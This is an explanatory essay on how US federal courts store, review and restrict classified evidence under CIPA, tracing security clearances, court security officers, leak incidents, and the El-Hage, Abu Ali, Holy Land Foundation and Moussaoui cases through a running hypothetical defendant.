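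If the CIA had also placed the cable in a compartment, to protect the clerk who overheard Keller, a safe in chambers would not be enough. Courts must keep SCI in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with special locks, walls that run from floor slab to ceiling slab, and an alarm that alerts armed guards. A compartmented Secret document therefore gets stricter protection than an ordinary Top Secret one. The federal courts in Manhattan and eastern Virginia, where such cases are common, have SCIFs. Elsewhere, the security officer builds one or finds one nearby, and the nearest may belong to the U.S. attorney or the FBI.

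Judges are sometimes reluctant to store a court's papers with one of the parties. In Portland, Oregon, lawyers for an Islamic charity gave a judge a top-secret document that the government had disclosed to the charity by mistake. It lay in a sealed envelope in his chambers for two weeks before a security officer examined it and found that it belonged in a secure room, or SCIF. The courthouse had none. The FBI had one in the city but was a party to the case. The charity's lawyers eventually agreed to let the document stay in the FBI's SCIF in a locked bag, to which only the judge and a security officer would have a key.

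Keller's lawyer reads the cable in a secure room and leaves it there, unless the protective order allows the lawyer to take custody of it. In the case of six men accused of plotting to attack Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, the defense lawyers worked in a secure room at the courthouse with a separate safe for each defendant.

Notes and drafts need the same care, because a document based on classified information may take on the classification of its source. In Minneapolis, the lawyers for Mohamed Warsame, who was accused of attending al-Qaeda training camps, had to use the secure room to write anything that referred to classified evidence. The court reporter had to prepare her classified transcripts there too, and lock her computer equipment in the safe. Nobody may handle classified information on an ordinary telephone, computer or email account. A judge in Chicago who wrote a secret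 opinion in a surveillance suit used a laptop from the security officer. The laptop and every draft stayed in the U.S. attorney's SCIF in the same building.

If Keller's lawyer now writes a motion that quotes the cable, the lawyer must file it under seal with the security officer and cannot use the courts' electronic filing system. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Guidelines for Cases Involving Classified Information* (2021), written for contract and patent disputes, contain the same ban. The officer asks the agency responsible for the information whether the motion contains anything classified. If it does, the officer marks the motion and locks it away. Otherwise, the motion should go into the public record. With the officer's permission, the lawyer can file routine requests, such as one for more time, directly on the public docket.

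Closed hearings take place in the courthouse if it has a suitable room, and the security officer must first certify that the room is secure. During Muhammad Salah's case in Chicago, deputy marshals also monitored the closed sessions electronically to guard against eavesdropping. The officer attends public hearings as well, to help the judge stop lawyers and witnesses from accidentally revealing classified information.

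Some documents are too sensitive to move. A Detroit judge investigating misconduct by terrorism prosecutors had to negotiate terms with the CIA's general counsel and go to Virginia to read the agency's records.

After the last appeal, the court hands its classified material to the security officer, who sends it to the Justice Department's head of security for storage. The officer securely disposes of anything the court does not have to keep.

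### Who needs a clearance, and what happens without one

Keller's lawyer and anyone else on the defense team who will read the cable, such as a paralegal or an investigator, need a clearance at least as high as its classification. Court reporters, law clerks and magistrate judges also need clearances. Judges with life tenure are exempt, but judges on the Court of Federal Claims serve fixed terms, so a case there moves to another judge if the first one lacks the right clearance.

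Under the Chief Justice's rules, jurors do not need clearances or investigations either. The rules suggest only that the judge consider warning jurors not to reveal what they learn. A juror may therefore read a document that the judge's clerk could not open without months of checks. In theory this is the weakest point in the system, but it would be hard to fix, because an executive branch that screened jurors for security would help choose the people who decide its own cases.

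Magistrate judges usually get a clearance within days, because the government investigated them when they took office. Other court staff usually wait some months, according to Reagan, though the government can sometimes grant an interim clearance while it investigates. A temporary law clerk may spend much of the job waiting, so the judge in Salah's case handled the classified issues without clerks. Only U.S. citizens can apply, which ruled out a Canadian clerk in a case about leaks to lobbyists. Judges who often hear cases with classified evidence have new clerks apply as soon as they are hired. In Minneapolis, the judge in Warsame's case kept work that would normally have gone to a magistrate judge, so that a second office would not need clearances.

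Defense lawyers sometimes refuse to apply for a clearance, and the government sometimes turns them down. One of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali's lawyers did not apply and the government rejected the other, so the court appointed a third who already had a clearance. Of the three, only that lawyer could read the classified evidence or attend the hearings about it. In Sacramento, lawyers for Hamid Hayat, accused of attending a terrorist training camp, did not want clearances. The security officer found no cleared defense lawyer in the area but identified two in a neighboring district. Neither was needed, because the defense agreed not to contest the evidence that rested on classified material.

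Salah's lawyers also chose not to apply for clearances. The judge met privately with them to learn what their defense required, then separately with the prosecutors to learn what the government had. These substitutes keep a case moving but disadvantage the defendant. A newly appointed lawyer is allowed to know the classified information but has to learn the case and earn the client's trust, while the lawyers who have already done both must leave the room when that information is discussed.

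### The objection that the government vets its opponents

The clearance requirement gives the Justice Department, which is prosecuting the case, a say in which lawyers can fully defend the accused. Three men accused over the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania objected to this before their trial in New York. Their lawyers argued that such a veto "offends the most elementary notions of fair play and impartial justice." Sand (1999) ruled against them in *United States v. Bin Laden*.

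CIPA does not mention security clearances, so Judge Leonard Sand first had to find authority to require them. Two trial courts, in Maryland and Tennessee, had written that the Chief Justice's rules gave judges no such authority. The relevant rule allows the government only to investigate the trustworthiness of people working for the defense and report to the judge. Sand responded that those courts had overlooked section 3 of CIPA, which covers protective orders. He thought Congress and the Chief Justice had meant to let the trial judge set the terms of those orders.

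On the right to counsel, he agreed that it would be "flatly unconstitutional" to let the government remove defense lawyers as it pleased, but he did not think this procedure allowed it. The security officer would be an officer of the court and could not tell prosecutors anything about the applications, including their outcomes. The government had offered to use outside contractors instead of FBI agents for the background checks. A rejected lawyer could appeal within the Justice Department and then privately to the judge, who would make the final decision.

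The defense conceded that some inquiry was appropriate. One lawyer suggested that the U.S. Attorney's Office investigate the lawyers without their cooperation and report to the judge. Sand saw no advantage in this, because it would have had prosecutors investigating their opponents' private lives and would have taken longer than the ordinary process, which already took more than two months. But he told the government to find out whether it could shorten the questionnaire, since the lawyers were not applying for government jobs.

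A few months later, *U.S. v. Bin Laden* (1999), a piece in the newsletter Punch and Jurists, still described the ruling as a step toward letting the government veto a defendant's choice of counsel. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the clearance requirement in 2008.

Sand's answer depends on judges being willing to overrule a security recommendation. He cited one encouraging example, the New York case *Pappas*, in which the judge gave a defense lawyer restricted access to at least some of the material despite a security officer's concerns about the lawyer. In Abu Ali's case, the court responded to the refusal by appointing someone else. An appeal to the judge also does little for a lawyer who cannot wait months to read the evidence.

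Clearances for court staff raise a different constitutional question, because they let the executive branch screen people who work for judges. Reagan notes that the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Smith* (1990) that these background investigations do not violate the separation of powers. That Tennessee case is unrelated to the trial of Richard Craig Smith. If nobody on the staff can get a clearance in time, the rules allow the court to borrow cleared government employees. If the court lacks a cleared court reporter, the judge may ask the prosecutor to have one designated.

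### Who the security officers work for

Security officers belong to the Justice Department's Litigation Security Group. In 2013, according to Reagan, the group had an associate director, nine security specialists who served the courts, two people who handled clearances and two assistants. A recent department organization chart, approved by Todd Blanche as acting Attorney General, still places the group's parent office in the management division.

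Later staffing figures are hard to find. In the case of Weldon Marshall, a defense contractor who kept nuclear command secrets at home, the court named one security officer and seven alternates, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), a news site for people with clearances. That would fit a group of about the same size.

The Justice Department and the agencies whose secrets are involved pay for these security arrangements, including building the SCIFs. This spares the courts a large expense, but it also means that the government pays for the rooms where opposing lawyers prepare their cases.

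The rules require the security officers to be neutral, and there are good reasons to think they mostly are. They are not lawyers, and they report to managers who have no part in prosecutions. They often help the government's opponents, who could not get clearances or handle classified papers without them. Burger's 1981 background memorandum described their duties as "ministerial", meaning that they had no power to decide who could see which material.

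The espionage prosecution of Brian Regan tested this separation. In his jail cell, the government found what looked like coded messages to his wife and children about where he had hidden information. Prosecutors wanted to search the defense team's SCIF for signs that he had written them on a computer there. The judge would not let the U.S. Attorney's Office or the FBI into the room and sent the security officers instead. That kept the defense's papers away from the prosecutors, though the security officers were still Justice Department employees.

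The department can influence both the choice of security officer and the officer's work. For each criminal case, it customarily recommends one person and several alternates, whereas a judge of the Court of Federal Claims gets several names and chooses among them. The officer must report any security violation to the department as well as to the judge. If a security rule is unclear, the judge decides what it means after consulting the officer, who may consult the department. The 1981 rules, as reprinted by Law Insider, tied the officers even more closely to the executive branch by requiring the agency that owned the secrets to agree to the department's recommendation.

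The officers are largely independent of the prosecutors, but not of the executive branch. They have little reason to help win a conviction, but their own department judges their work, which gives them reason to be cautious about secrets. A judge with no experience of classified cases will find it hard to question their advice.

The defense risks revealing more when its filings go for classification review. Keller's sealed motion may set out her whole defense, and the agency that reviews it may be the CIA, whose cable is at issue. The Chief Justice's rules do not forbid the agency from telling prosecutors what it reads. A judge can forbid this in the protective order. In Poindexter's case, the two sides made a similar agreement to keep prosecutors from learning which documents the defense had chosen.

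### The record on leaks

Patrick Fitzgerald, one of the prosecutors in the embassy bombings case, said that when you saw how much classified information it involved without any leaks, "you get pretty darn confident" in the federal courts. Two defense lawyers in the case agreed that the trial had revealed no sensitive intelligence. Their comments appear in *In Pursuit of Justice* (Zabel and Benjamin, 2008), a study of terrorism trials by two former federal prosecutors. Zabel and Benjamin knew of no important security breach in any terrorism case where CIPA had been invoked.

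*The Case Against a Special Terrorism Court* (2009) made the same finding a year later. It counted more than 100 terrorism cases in federal court since September 11, 2001, none of them dismissed for reasons related to classified information. Human Rights First, the advocacy group that published both this paper and the 2008 study, was arguing against a separate court for terrorism suspects, so it had an interest in the result. Both findings also rest on the public record, and an intelligence agency that lost a source because of a trial might well not disclose it.

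Supporters of a separate court usually cite two leaks from the 1990s. In the trial of Sheikh Omar Abdel Rahman over a plot to bomb New York landmarks, prosecutors gave the defense a list of some 200 people and organizations they regarded as co-conspirators, including Osama bin Laden. Andrew McCarthy, who prosecuted the case, later wrote that the list had reached bin Laden in Sudan and alerted him that investigators had connected him to the plot. The list was not classified, and Human Rights First's *Another Anti-Federal Court Argument Crumbles* blamed McCarthy for not asking the court to protect it.

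Michael Mukasey, a former federal judge in New York, wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2007 that testimony in Ramzi Yousef's trial about the delivery of a telephone battery had warned terrorists that a communications link was no longer safe, and that they stopped using it. Zabel and Benjamin could not confirm his account. They suspected that Mukasey was thinking of evidence from the embassy bombings trial about a battery pack for bin Laden's satellite phone. They found no indication that the government had asked the court to keep the battery evidence secret.

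If either story is true, the failure came before the custody rules could apply. CIPA protects information only after somebody has recognized it as secret, and a prosecutor preparing a case may not see why a list of names or a battery would matter to an enemy. A special court would have the same problem unless it withheld far more of the evidence from the defense.

The government was responsible for some of the known lapses in storage and handling, such as the unsecured boxes in the Wilson case and the mistaken disclosure to the charity in Portland.

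Joshua Schulte later committed the clearest breach by a defendant. He had written hacking tools for the CIA, then stolen the agency's archive of them and sent it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reported in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* that in about April 2018, while in jail awaiting trial, he sent reporters at two newspapers the affidavit that the FBI had used to get a warrant for his apartment. A protective order forbade him to share it, as he acknowledged in recorded phone calls.

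The judge warned Schulte not to break the order again. That summer and fall, Schulte used smuggled cellphones to open encrypted accounts, and emailed a reporter classified details about the CIA's development network and the size of particular groups. According to emptywheel's *The Discovery Refrigerator*, a blog post about the trial, he also described about 200 people who might have had access to the network's backups. The jury found that this description contained national defense information. He was convicted of contempt of court in 2020, and in 2024 he was sentenced to 40 years for contempt, espionage and child pornography offenses.

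Schulte could describe the CIA's network from memory because he had worked on it, so keeping documents in a SCIF could not have prevented that disclosure. The affidavit is more troubling for the courts because he sent it out despite a protective order. Lawyers who break such an order risk their careers, but Schulte was already facing decades in prison, so the threat of contempt did little to deter him. In October 2018 the Justice Department imposed special restrictions on his communications. The Washington Times (2019) reported that prosecutors defended the restrictions by arguing that he had already leaked classified information from the jail.

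## The embassy bombings trial: lawyers who see what their clients may not

Unlike Schulte, most terrorism defendants do not already know the secrets in their cases, so a judge can try to keep those secrets from them by showing the classified evidence only to a defense lawyer with a security clearance. The leading decision on whether this is constitutional arose from the bombings of August 7, 1998, when al Qaeda operatives set off truck bombs outside the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people, including twelve Americans.

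Wadih El-Hage went on trial in New York with three other men. His lawyers, Schmidt and Dratel (2004), recount in *Turning the Tables* that he was an American citizen born in Lebanon who had worked openly for Osama bin Laden's businesses in Sudan. He then lived in Kenya, and returned to the United States eleven months before the bombings. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring with al Qaeda to kill Americans and of lying to a grand jury, but not of taking part in the bombings themselves. According to *In re Terrorist Bombings of U.S. Embassies* (2008), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, he had led al Qaeda's Nairobi cell and brought it a message from bin Laden to prepare for military activity. El-Hage said he had associated with al Qaeda members without knowing of their violent aims. That defense depended on what he knew and when, which he could explain better than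 any lawyer.

### The order and the closed hearings

Sand (1999), in *United States v. El-Hage*, applied the clearance requirement to defendants and defense witnesses as well as to lawyers and their staff. El-Hage's lawyers received clearances, but he did not, because the regulations require evidence of loyalty and trustworthiness as well as citizenship. His lawyers could therefore read documents they could not show him or discuss with him.

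The government had a particular reason to distrust El-Hage. It said that al Qaeda followed the trials of its associates, and that a co-defendant, Ali Mohamed, had sent El-Hage a document about the trial of Sheikh Omar Abdel Rahman to pass on to bin Laden. Prosecutors believed that the defense in that trial had received the document but that nobody had filed it publicly. If they were right, El-Hage had already helped to pass a nonpublic trial document to bin Laden.

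In July 2000 El-Hage's lawyers listed the classified material they expected to need and asked Judge Sand to hold CIPA unconstitutional as applied to him. The government declassified some of the material, including recordings from four telephone lines in Kenya and three faxes that El-Hage had allegedly sent, so the lawyers could discuss those items with him. Sand considered the four items still in dispute in closed hearings on five days in February 2001, with El-Hage excluded.

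On the first day, the defense described what it wanted to disclose. Sand then sent the defense lawyers out while prosecutors explained why the material had to stay secret, and sent the prosecutors out while the defense explained how it would use it. The defense wanted the first item, a document, to cross-examine a government witness. Prosecutors instead offered a stipulation, a statement of fact that both sides accept. Sand thought the stipulation would put the defense "so much more ahead of the game" than the document would, since the witness might say he did not recall seeing it.

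The second item was supposed to help show El-Hage's state of mind during a transaction, but his lawyers conceded that he had never known the facts in it. The government stipulated to those facts anyway. It also stipulated to the facts in the third item, and the defense agreed that this was enough. The lawyers had not seen the fourth item. Sand read a private government filing about it, assured them that it did not have the significance they supposed, and refused them access.

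Schmidt and Dratel came to see stipulations as an opportunity. One witness testified that El-Hage had asked him about flying Stinger missiles from Afghanistan to Sudan for bin Laden. The lawyers had classified material they could use against the witness, but agreed not to use it in exchange for a stipulation. They advise other defense lawyers to write a "wish list" of facts they want the jury to accept and then bargain for them, because the government cannot contradict what it has agreed to. This is good advice, but lawyers have to know which facts to ask for.

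The jury convicted all four men in May 2001, and Sand sentenced El-Hage to life in prison.

### The right to a lawyer who can ask questions

El-Hage argued on appeal that the order had deprived him of his Sixth Amendment right to counsel. His lawyers had told Sand that several classified items "must be discussed with Mr. El-Hage prior to his testimony". Without that discussion, they could not prepare him to testify or learn from him how to question the government's witnesses. He also argued that the order had kept him from presenting a defense, and that he should have been allowed to attend the closed hearings.

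The Second Circuit rejected all these arguments in November 2008. It started with two Supreme Court decisions about defendants who were partway through testifying. *Geders v. United States* (1976) struck down an order that stopped a defendant from speaking to his lawyer overnight, while *Perry v. Leeke* (1989) allowed a ban during a fifteen-minute break. The Second Circuit had earlier concluded from these cases that a judge may restrict what lawyer and client discuss if an important interest requires it and the restriction is limited and "carefully tailored".

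The interest in secrecy was strong here. Sand had found that a leak could be "a particularly disastrous security breach" and might cost lives, since the investigation was ongoing. El-Hage's appeal identified no error in that finding. The judges in *Geders* and *Perry*, by contrast, had only been trying to prevent lawyers from coaching witnesses.

The court also considered the restriction narrow. The lawyers could read the classified documents, and they could tell El-Hage the relevant facts once the government had declassified or stipulated to them. He was denied only the documents themselves. The court compared the arrangement to commercial lawsuits in which the most sensitive business papers are for "Attorneys' Eyes Only". The comparison shows that such restrictions are familiar, but El-Hage risked life in prison, which is more serious than losing a commercial suit.

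The court allowed El-Hage's exclusion from the hearings, relying partly on *United States v. Bell*, a 1972 case in which a judge sent a defendant out of the room while a witness described the profile airlines used to spot hijackers. El-Hage's lawyers had attended for him, and the hearings concerned the handling of evidence, not his guilt.

On appeal, his lawyers said they would file a separate classified brief identifying the items he could have helped them interpret, but they never did. The Second Circuit therefore assumed that he meant the items from the February hearings, read them and found that he had no right to any of them. It never had to decide what happens when a defendant can point to a document that only he could have explained. Such a defendant would have trouble proving this, because the order stops his lawyer, who has read the document, from discussing it with him, and he is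 the one who knows what is wrong with it.

### A nickname only the client would recognize

Suppose the CIA has a second report on Ruth Keller, the invented camera seller, and only her lawyer may read it. According to the report, "Ruthie" telephoned the buyer on March 5 and agreed to relabel the cameras as medical equipment. An analyst took Ruthie to be Keller, but nobody calls Keller that. Ruthie is the nickname of a sales agent who used to work for her. Keller would see the mistake in seconds if she could read the report, but her lawyer has no reason to suspect one.

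A careful lawyer can partly work around the order by asking Keller what people call her, where she was throughout March and who else dealt with the buyer. But asking who Ruthie is would reveal what the report says. Indirect questioning also takes time and a client who can concentrate. El-Hage spent most of his first year in jail in solitary confinement, and a psychiatrist hired by the defense found that his thinking, concentration and memory had suffered. Sand eased the conditions for a while. Two months before the trial, a co-defendant stabbed a guard in the eye, and jail officials then made the conditions harsher than before.

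The Second Circuit's reasoning works for Keller if the government gives her a summary that includes the date and the nickname. It fails if the summary includes only the claim that "Keller agreed to relabel the cameras", because she can deny the claim but cannot explain how the mistake arose. If only a few people in the buyer's office use the nickname, the government may refuse to release it for fear of exposing its source. Stipulations worked reasonably well for El-Hage because his lawyers knew which facts they wanted to prove, but they are much less useful against an error that nobody on the defense side has noticed.

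A similar situation arose in the prosecution of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the government accused of financing Hamas. King (2011) describes the evidence in *United States of America v. Mohammad El-Mezain*, her opinion for the Fifth Circuit. Investigators had intercepted tens of thousands of telephone calls and faxes, mostly in Arabic. FBI translators summarized about 9,600 calls in English and skipped those they considered irrelevant to the investigation. The government declassified the summaries, along with all the intercepts for four of its eight surveillance targets. Only cleared lawyers could listen to the rest. These lawyers did not understand Arabic and could not play the recordings to the clients whose voices were on them.

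The defendants wanted to search for calls showing that they had meant to obey the law. The government offered to consider declassifying particular calls if the defense identified them by date or speaker, and the trial judge approved this plan. King agreed, reasoning as the D.C. Circuit had in Yunis's case that people who took part in a conversation can say what might help them. These defendants also had the summaries to help them remember. She also noted that the defense had tried using cleared translators, but one lost his clearance and the lawyers stopped using the others because the process was unwieldy and produced little.

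King's answer is fair for calls that the defendants remembered, but less convincing for a passing remark made years earlier in a call that an FBI translator had decided was not worth summarizing. As with El-Hage's missing brief, the court had no actual example to judge, because the defense never used the procedure.

### Abu Ali and the jury's copy

The *Abu Ali* case concerned the government's use of a secret document to convict a defendant. Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, an American studying in Saudi Arabia, faced charges that included conspiring to assassinate the President. The evidence included two messages from 2003. In the first, dated May 27, someone signing himself "Hani" wrote that he had heard about "the children's sickness" and wished them a speedy recovery. Prosecutors said that Hani was Abu Ali and that the sickness was a series of Saudi raids on al Qaeda safe houses in Medina. In the reply,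 dated June 6, the writer reported surviving "the accident" and told the recipient to prepare for a medical checkup. Prosecutors took this as a warning that Abu Ali might be arrested next.

The government gave Abu Ali copies of the messages with the dates, greetings, full text and signature, but without certain identifying and forensic details. Nina Ginsberg, the cleared lawyer the court had appointed for him, received the complete documents. In a closed hearing, she questioned an employee of the communications company about how it had found and handled the messages. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit approved these procedures in *United States v. Ali* (2008). It ruled that the trial judge could withhold the details from Abu Ali and exclude him from the hearings because he had the substance of the messages and a lawyer who could examine the rest.

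But the judge then let the jurors read the complete versions. The Fourth Circuit held that this took the Act "one step too far". Judges may weigh secrecy against a defendant's needs when deciding what he gets in discovery, but they may not weigh it against his "right to see the evidence which will be used to convict him".

Neither set of defense lawyers had made this objection clearly. Ginsberg, who had both versions, did not object to the jury receiving the fuller one. The uncleared lawyers complained mainly that calling the papers secret would make their client look dangerous. The appeals judges said they were "more than a little troubled" by the lack of a clear objection, but considered the point anyway. The confusion probably arose because the defense was split in two, and the lawyers who had run the case from the start could not see what was missing from their copies.

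The court upheld the conviction because it was satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt that the error had not affected the verdict. Abu Ali had known every word of the messages well before trial and had never denied taking part in the exchange. He had told Saudi interrogators that he was in touch with the other man after the raids. He had asked for the missing details to show that American and Saudi officials were working together when he confessed, which might have kept his confessions out of evidence. He did not argue until the appeal that he could have looked for an alibi for the times of the messages, and the court thought this was too late.

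This reasoning is strong on what the messages said but weaker on who wrote them. The government had removed identifying details, which a defendant might be able to rebut, and the company's employee admitted at trial that she had no way of knowing whether Abu Ali was a party to the messages. To connect him to them, the court relied largely on his confessions, which he said the Saudis had obtained by torture, although the courts found them voluntary.

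Vladeck (2018), a law professor, calls the error a "clear violation" of the right to confront the evidence. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2008) framed the question Abu Ali brought to the Supreme Court as whether such an error can ever be harmless. The Court declined to hear the case in 2009. The ruling on the error gave later defendants a clear rule but did not help Abu Ali.

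### Witnesses under false names

At the Holy Land trial, the government called two Israeli witnesses whose names it would not reveal even to cleared defense lawyers. "Avi", a legal adviser to the Israeli Security Agency, testified as an expert on Hamas's finances. "Major Lior", an Israeli army officer, vouched for documents that soldiers had seized. Avi's testimony mattered more. The defendants said they had given money to genuine charities in the West Bank and Gaza, but Avi testified that Hamas controlled every charity committee named in the indictment.

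The defendants relied on *Smith v. Illinois* (1968), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant was entitled to the real name of a witness who claimed to have bought drugs from him. A name lets the defense check a witness's credentials, find people who know his reputation and look for past lies. King replied that only the witness and the defendant in *Smith* had testified about the crucial events, and that nobody there had raised a danger to the witness's safety. Hamas and other groups sought out Israeli security officers and published descriptions of them. Both Israeli and American law classified the two men's names.

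Instead of the names, the defense received more than twenty volumes of material that Avi had used to form his opinions. Its lawyers could question him about his training, his legal education and any bias toward Israelis in the West Bank. They got him to admit that he had never visited one of the committees, and asked whether he knew that an American government aid agency had given money to a committee he linked to Hamas. The lawyers told the jury they could not look him up, and the judge told jurors they could consider the false names when deciding how much to believe the witnesses.

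The defendants proposed a compromise used in a Colombian drug case, *United States v. Celis*, in which defense lawyers had learned the witnesses' real names a few days before they testified. King thought this was "unlikely to yield useful information", because anyone who knew Avi's name would probably be unable or unwilling to discuss him. If so, the secrecy was so complete that lifting part of it would not have helped. In a 2010 brief, *United States v. El-Mezain et al*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers stressed that Avi was unknown to the defendants' own attorneys as well as to the jury and the public. When the defendants went to the Supreme Court, the association supported them with a brief in *Elashi v. United States*, which set out their argument that appeals courts disagreed about anonymous testimony. The Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

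The defense could use the twenty volumes to test Avi's opinions, which rested mostly on documents, but the volumes were little help in testing his credibility. The defense had no way to find out whether he had misled a court before.

### What the government may withhold, and what it may use

Together, the three decisions let the government withhold classified information before trial, or show it only to cleared counsel, as long as the defendant can still get a fair trial. Once the government offers something to the jury as proof of guilt, the defendant must see it too. *El-Mezain* doesn't fit neatly under either rule. The defendants heard everything the jurors heard, and neither group knew the witnesses' names, but the government withheld information the defense could have used to challenge testimony that helped convict the defendants.

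The distinction makes sense, because a jury cannot convict someone on a document it never sees. But withheld evidence can still do harm without reaching the jury. If Keller's lawyer believes the report about Ruthie, he may advise her not to testify, or to plead guilty.

Prosecutors tend to compare disclosure to counsel alone with no disclosure at all. In El-Hage's case they said they had chosen to give "more, rather than less, discovery to cleared defense counsel", and Sand observed that he would readily have let them withhold much of it. If courts required prosecutors to share with the defendant everything they share with the lawyer, they would probably share less with the lawyer. Just Security's guide says that prosecutors need a judge's approval to disclose material only to counsel.

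Schmidt and Dratel argue that Congress wrote the Act to stop graymail, which El-Hage was in no position to attempt. They consider it unconstitutional to apply the Act to a defendant like him, because the right to confront evidence belongs to the accused and a lawyer cannot exercise it alone. Keeping secrets from a client also damages his trust in his lawyer, which is already hard to win when the government pays the lawyer.

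The defense lawyers concede that secrecy sometimes helped them. They could explain their needs to Sand without prosecutors present, and he made allowances. When they could not get a firsthand witness to an American missile attack in Somalia, he let them call a secondhand one, and the government withdrew a related allegation from the case.

Prosecutors are right that showing a document only to the defense lawyer is better than not disclosing it at all, and El-Hage's stipulations show that a diligent judge can recover much of what the client loses. But the fairness of this restriction depends on which facts still reach the defendant. If a judge presses the government to release names, dates and places, the defendant has a chance to spot a mistake even if he can't see the document.

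## The Moussaoui case: written substitutes for witnesses out of reach

Zacarias Moussaoui, whom prosecutors charged over the September 11 attacks, wanted testimony from captured al Qaeda members whom the United States was holding and questioning in secret. Neither he nor his lawyers with security clearances could speak to them, whereas El-Hage's lawyers could read most of the secret evidence in dispute in their case.

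Moussaoui, a French citizen, was training on a jet simulator in Minnesota when his instructor became suspicious. The authorities arrested him on August 16, 2001 for overstaying his visa, so he was in custody during the September 11 attacks. Prosecutors charged him with six conspiracies and sought the death penalty on four. His defense was that he belonged to al Qaeda but was meant for a later operation, and that he had not joined the September 11 plot or known about it.

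Other members of al Qaeda were best placed to confirm this, and in September 2002 Moussaoui began asking for access to several of them. He was representing himself by then, but he had no security clearance and could not read the classified evidence in his case. The judge had kept cleared lawyers on as standby counsel, and they read the evidence and filed motions supporting his requests.

### The order and the refusal

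At the end of January 2003 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that the first of these prisoners, called Witness A in the court papers, had extensive knowledge of the plot and could support Moussaoui's account. She ordered a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, but refused to make the government bring him to the trial or let the defense meet him unmonitored. The witness would answer by video from an undisclosed place, while Moussaoui and the lawyers for both sides sat with the judge. In August she ordered depositions of Witnesses B and C on the same terms.

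The government refused to comply with either order. It argued that interrupting the interrogations could deprive it of information about future attacks, and that other governments would stop cooperating if American judges could override promises of confidentiality. In *U.S. v. Moussaoui*, her 2003 opinion on the consequences of the refusal, Brinkema wrote that she had to accept this argument as the government's reasoned judgment.

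Standby counsel asked Brinkema to dismiss the charges, as the judge in the Fernandez case had done. Prosecutors did not object, because dismissal was the surest way to get the dispute before the appeals court. Their first appeal had failed that June because the deposition order was not yet appealable. But Brinkema thought so much work had gone into the case that she should look for a lesser penalty.

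Judge Leonie Brinkema considered what the missing testimony might have proved and removed that issue from the case. Because the witnesses might have cleared Moussaoui of involvement in September 11, she barred prosecutors from arguing that he had taken part in the attacks or known about them. They also could not play the cockpit recordings or show the jury video of the towers collapsing. She removed the death penalty because jurors who believed the witnesses might have found him ineligible for it. She kept the conspiracy charges because prosecutors could prove them without connecting him to the attacks.

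The penalty closely matched what the defense had lost. It would also have made the trial strange, because jurors who remembered September 11 would have heard about an al Qaeda member learning to fly a jet but no evidence connecting him to the attacks. The approach was never tested at trial because the government appealed and the Fourth Circuit lifted the sanctions.

### A test borrowed from the Act

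The government first argued on appeal that an American court cannot summon foreigners who are abroad, which is ordinarily true. But Wilkins, Williams and Gregory (2004) explained in *United States v. Moussaoui* that a court that wants a prisoner's testimony sends its order to the jailer. Here the ultimate jailer appeared to be Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, whom the court could certainly reach. Prosecutors complained that the capture of the witnesses was "a windfall" for Moussaoui. The judges agreed, but saw no reason why he should not benefit from it.

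They also accepted that interrupting the interrogations could do great damage, but held that once the government prosecutes someone, the balance between secrecy and a fair trial depends "primarily, if not solely" on whether the evidence is material to the defense. Because Moussaoui had never been able to speak to the witnesses, he only had to show plausibly that they would help him. He had done so for all three, most clearly for Witness B, who had indicated that Moussaoui knew little about operations. The government could refuse to produce the witnesses, but Moussaoui was then owed some remedy.

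CIPA did not strictly apply, because an order letting a defendant question a witness is neither a handover of documents under section 4 nor a disclosure by the defense under section 6. The government had nevertheless cited section 6(e) when it refused to comply with the order, and the Congressional Research Service notes that both courts looked to the Act for guidance. The Fourth Circuit borrowed the Act's test for substitutes and asked whether written statements could put Moussaoui "as nearly as possible" in the position he would have been in with the depositions. It decided they could, so it did not have to choose a sanction.

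This stretched the test a long way, because no one could compare Moussaoui's substitutes with depositions that had never taken place. With Ruth Keller's cable, a judge can compare the summary with the original and see what is missing.

### Who chose the words

The substitutes were to come from reports that interrogators had written for military and intelligence agencies, not for a court. Officials had copied the passages about Moussaoui and September 11 into documents called summaries, which defense lawyers with security clearances had. The government then used the summaries to draft statements for the jury.

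Brinkema had rejected those drafts. They omitted things Witness A had said in Moussaoui's favor and included at least one incriminating inference that the witness had not made. She found the summaries accurate but distrusted the reports behind them, which had no quotation marks to distinguish a witness's own words from an interrogator's paraphrase.

The Fourth Circuit agreed that the drafts were unfair, but not that the reports were unusable. It reasoned that the interrogators had a "profound interest in obtaining accurate information", because others would rely on it to prevent attacks. It then set out a different way of preparing the substitutes:

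1. The defense lawyers choose passages from the summaries, keeping the exact wording as far as possible.
2. The government may object, or ask for further passages that explain or clarify those chosen.
3. The judge rules on the objections and compiles the statements, changing names of people or places if security requires it.
4. Only Moussaoui may put the statements before the jury, and he may decide not to.

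Moussaoui feared that the second step would leave the statements "larded with inculpatory information", so the judges limited it. The government could correct a passage that made Witness A sound more senior in al Qaeda than he was, but it could not add a damaging remark merely because the same witness had said it. It also could not use CIPA afterwards to propose a different version. Judge Roger Gregory, who dissented in part, worried that this left the government too little control over what the jury would hear.

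The judge would have to tell jurors that the statements were what the witnesses would say if called, and that they came from interviews over weeks or months, under conditions that gave some guarantee of reliability. She could not tell them that the statements were true. She would also have to disclose that members of the prosecution team had contributed to the process.

That last warning resulted from a late correction. The court first ruled in April 2004, believing that prosecutors had no part in the interrogations. Twenty days later, prosecutors wrote that members of their team, including FBI agents, had supplied information for the interrogations, although others decided whether to use it. The judges found that this had not been unfair to Moussaoui, but ordered Brinkema to give him a similar opportunity to contribute, without letting prosecutors see what he submitted. Most of the details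 are redacted in the published opinion. Judge Karen Williams suggested a process like that of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, which had reportedly sent written questions to al Qaeda prisoners that spring.

### What a summary cannot answer

Gregory agreed that Moussaoui had a right to the testimony but thought the substitutes were a poor replacement. Whether Moussaoui could be executed depended on whether he had taken part in the attacks or known of them in advance, and his lawyers could not ask the people who knew. The jurors would not see the witnesses either, so they could not judge their manner.

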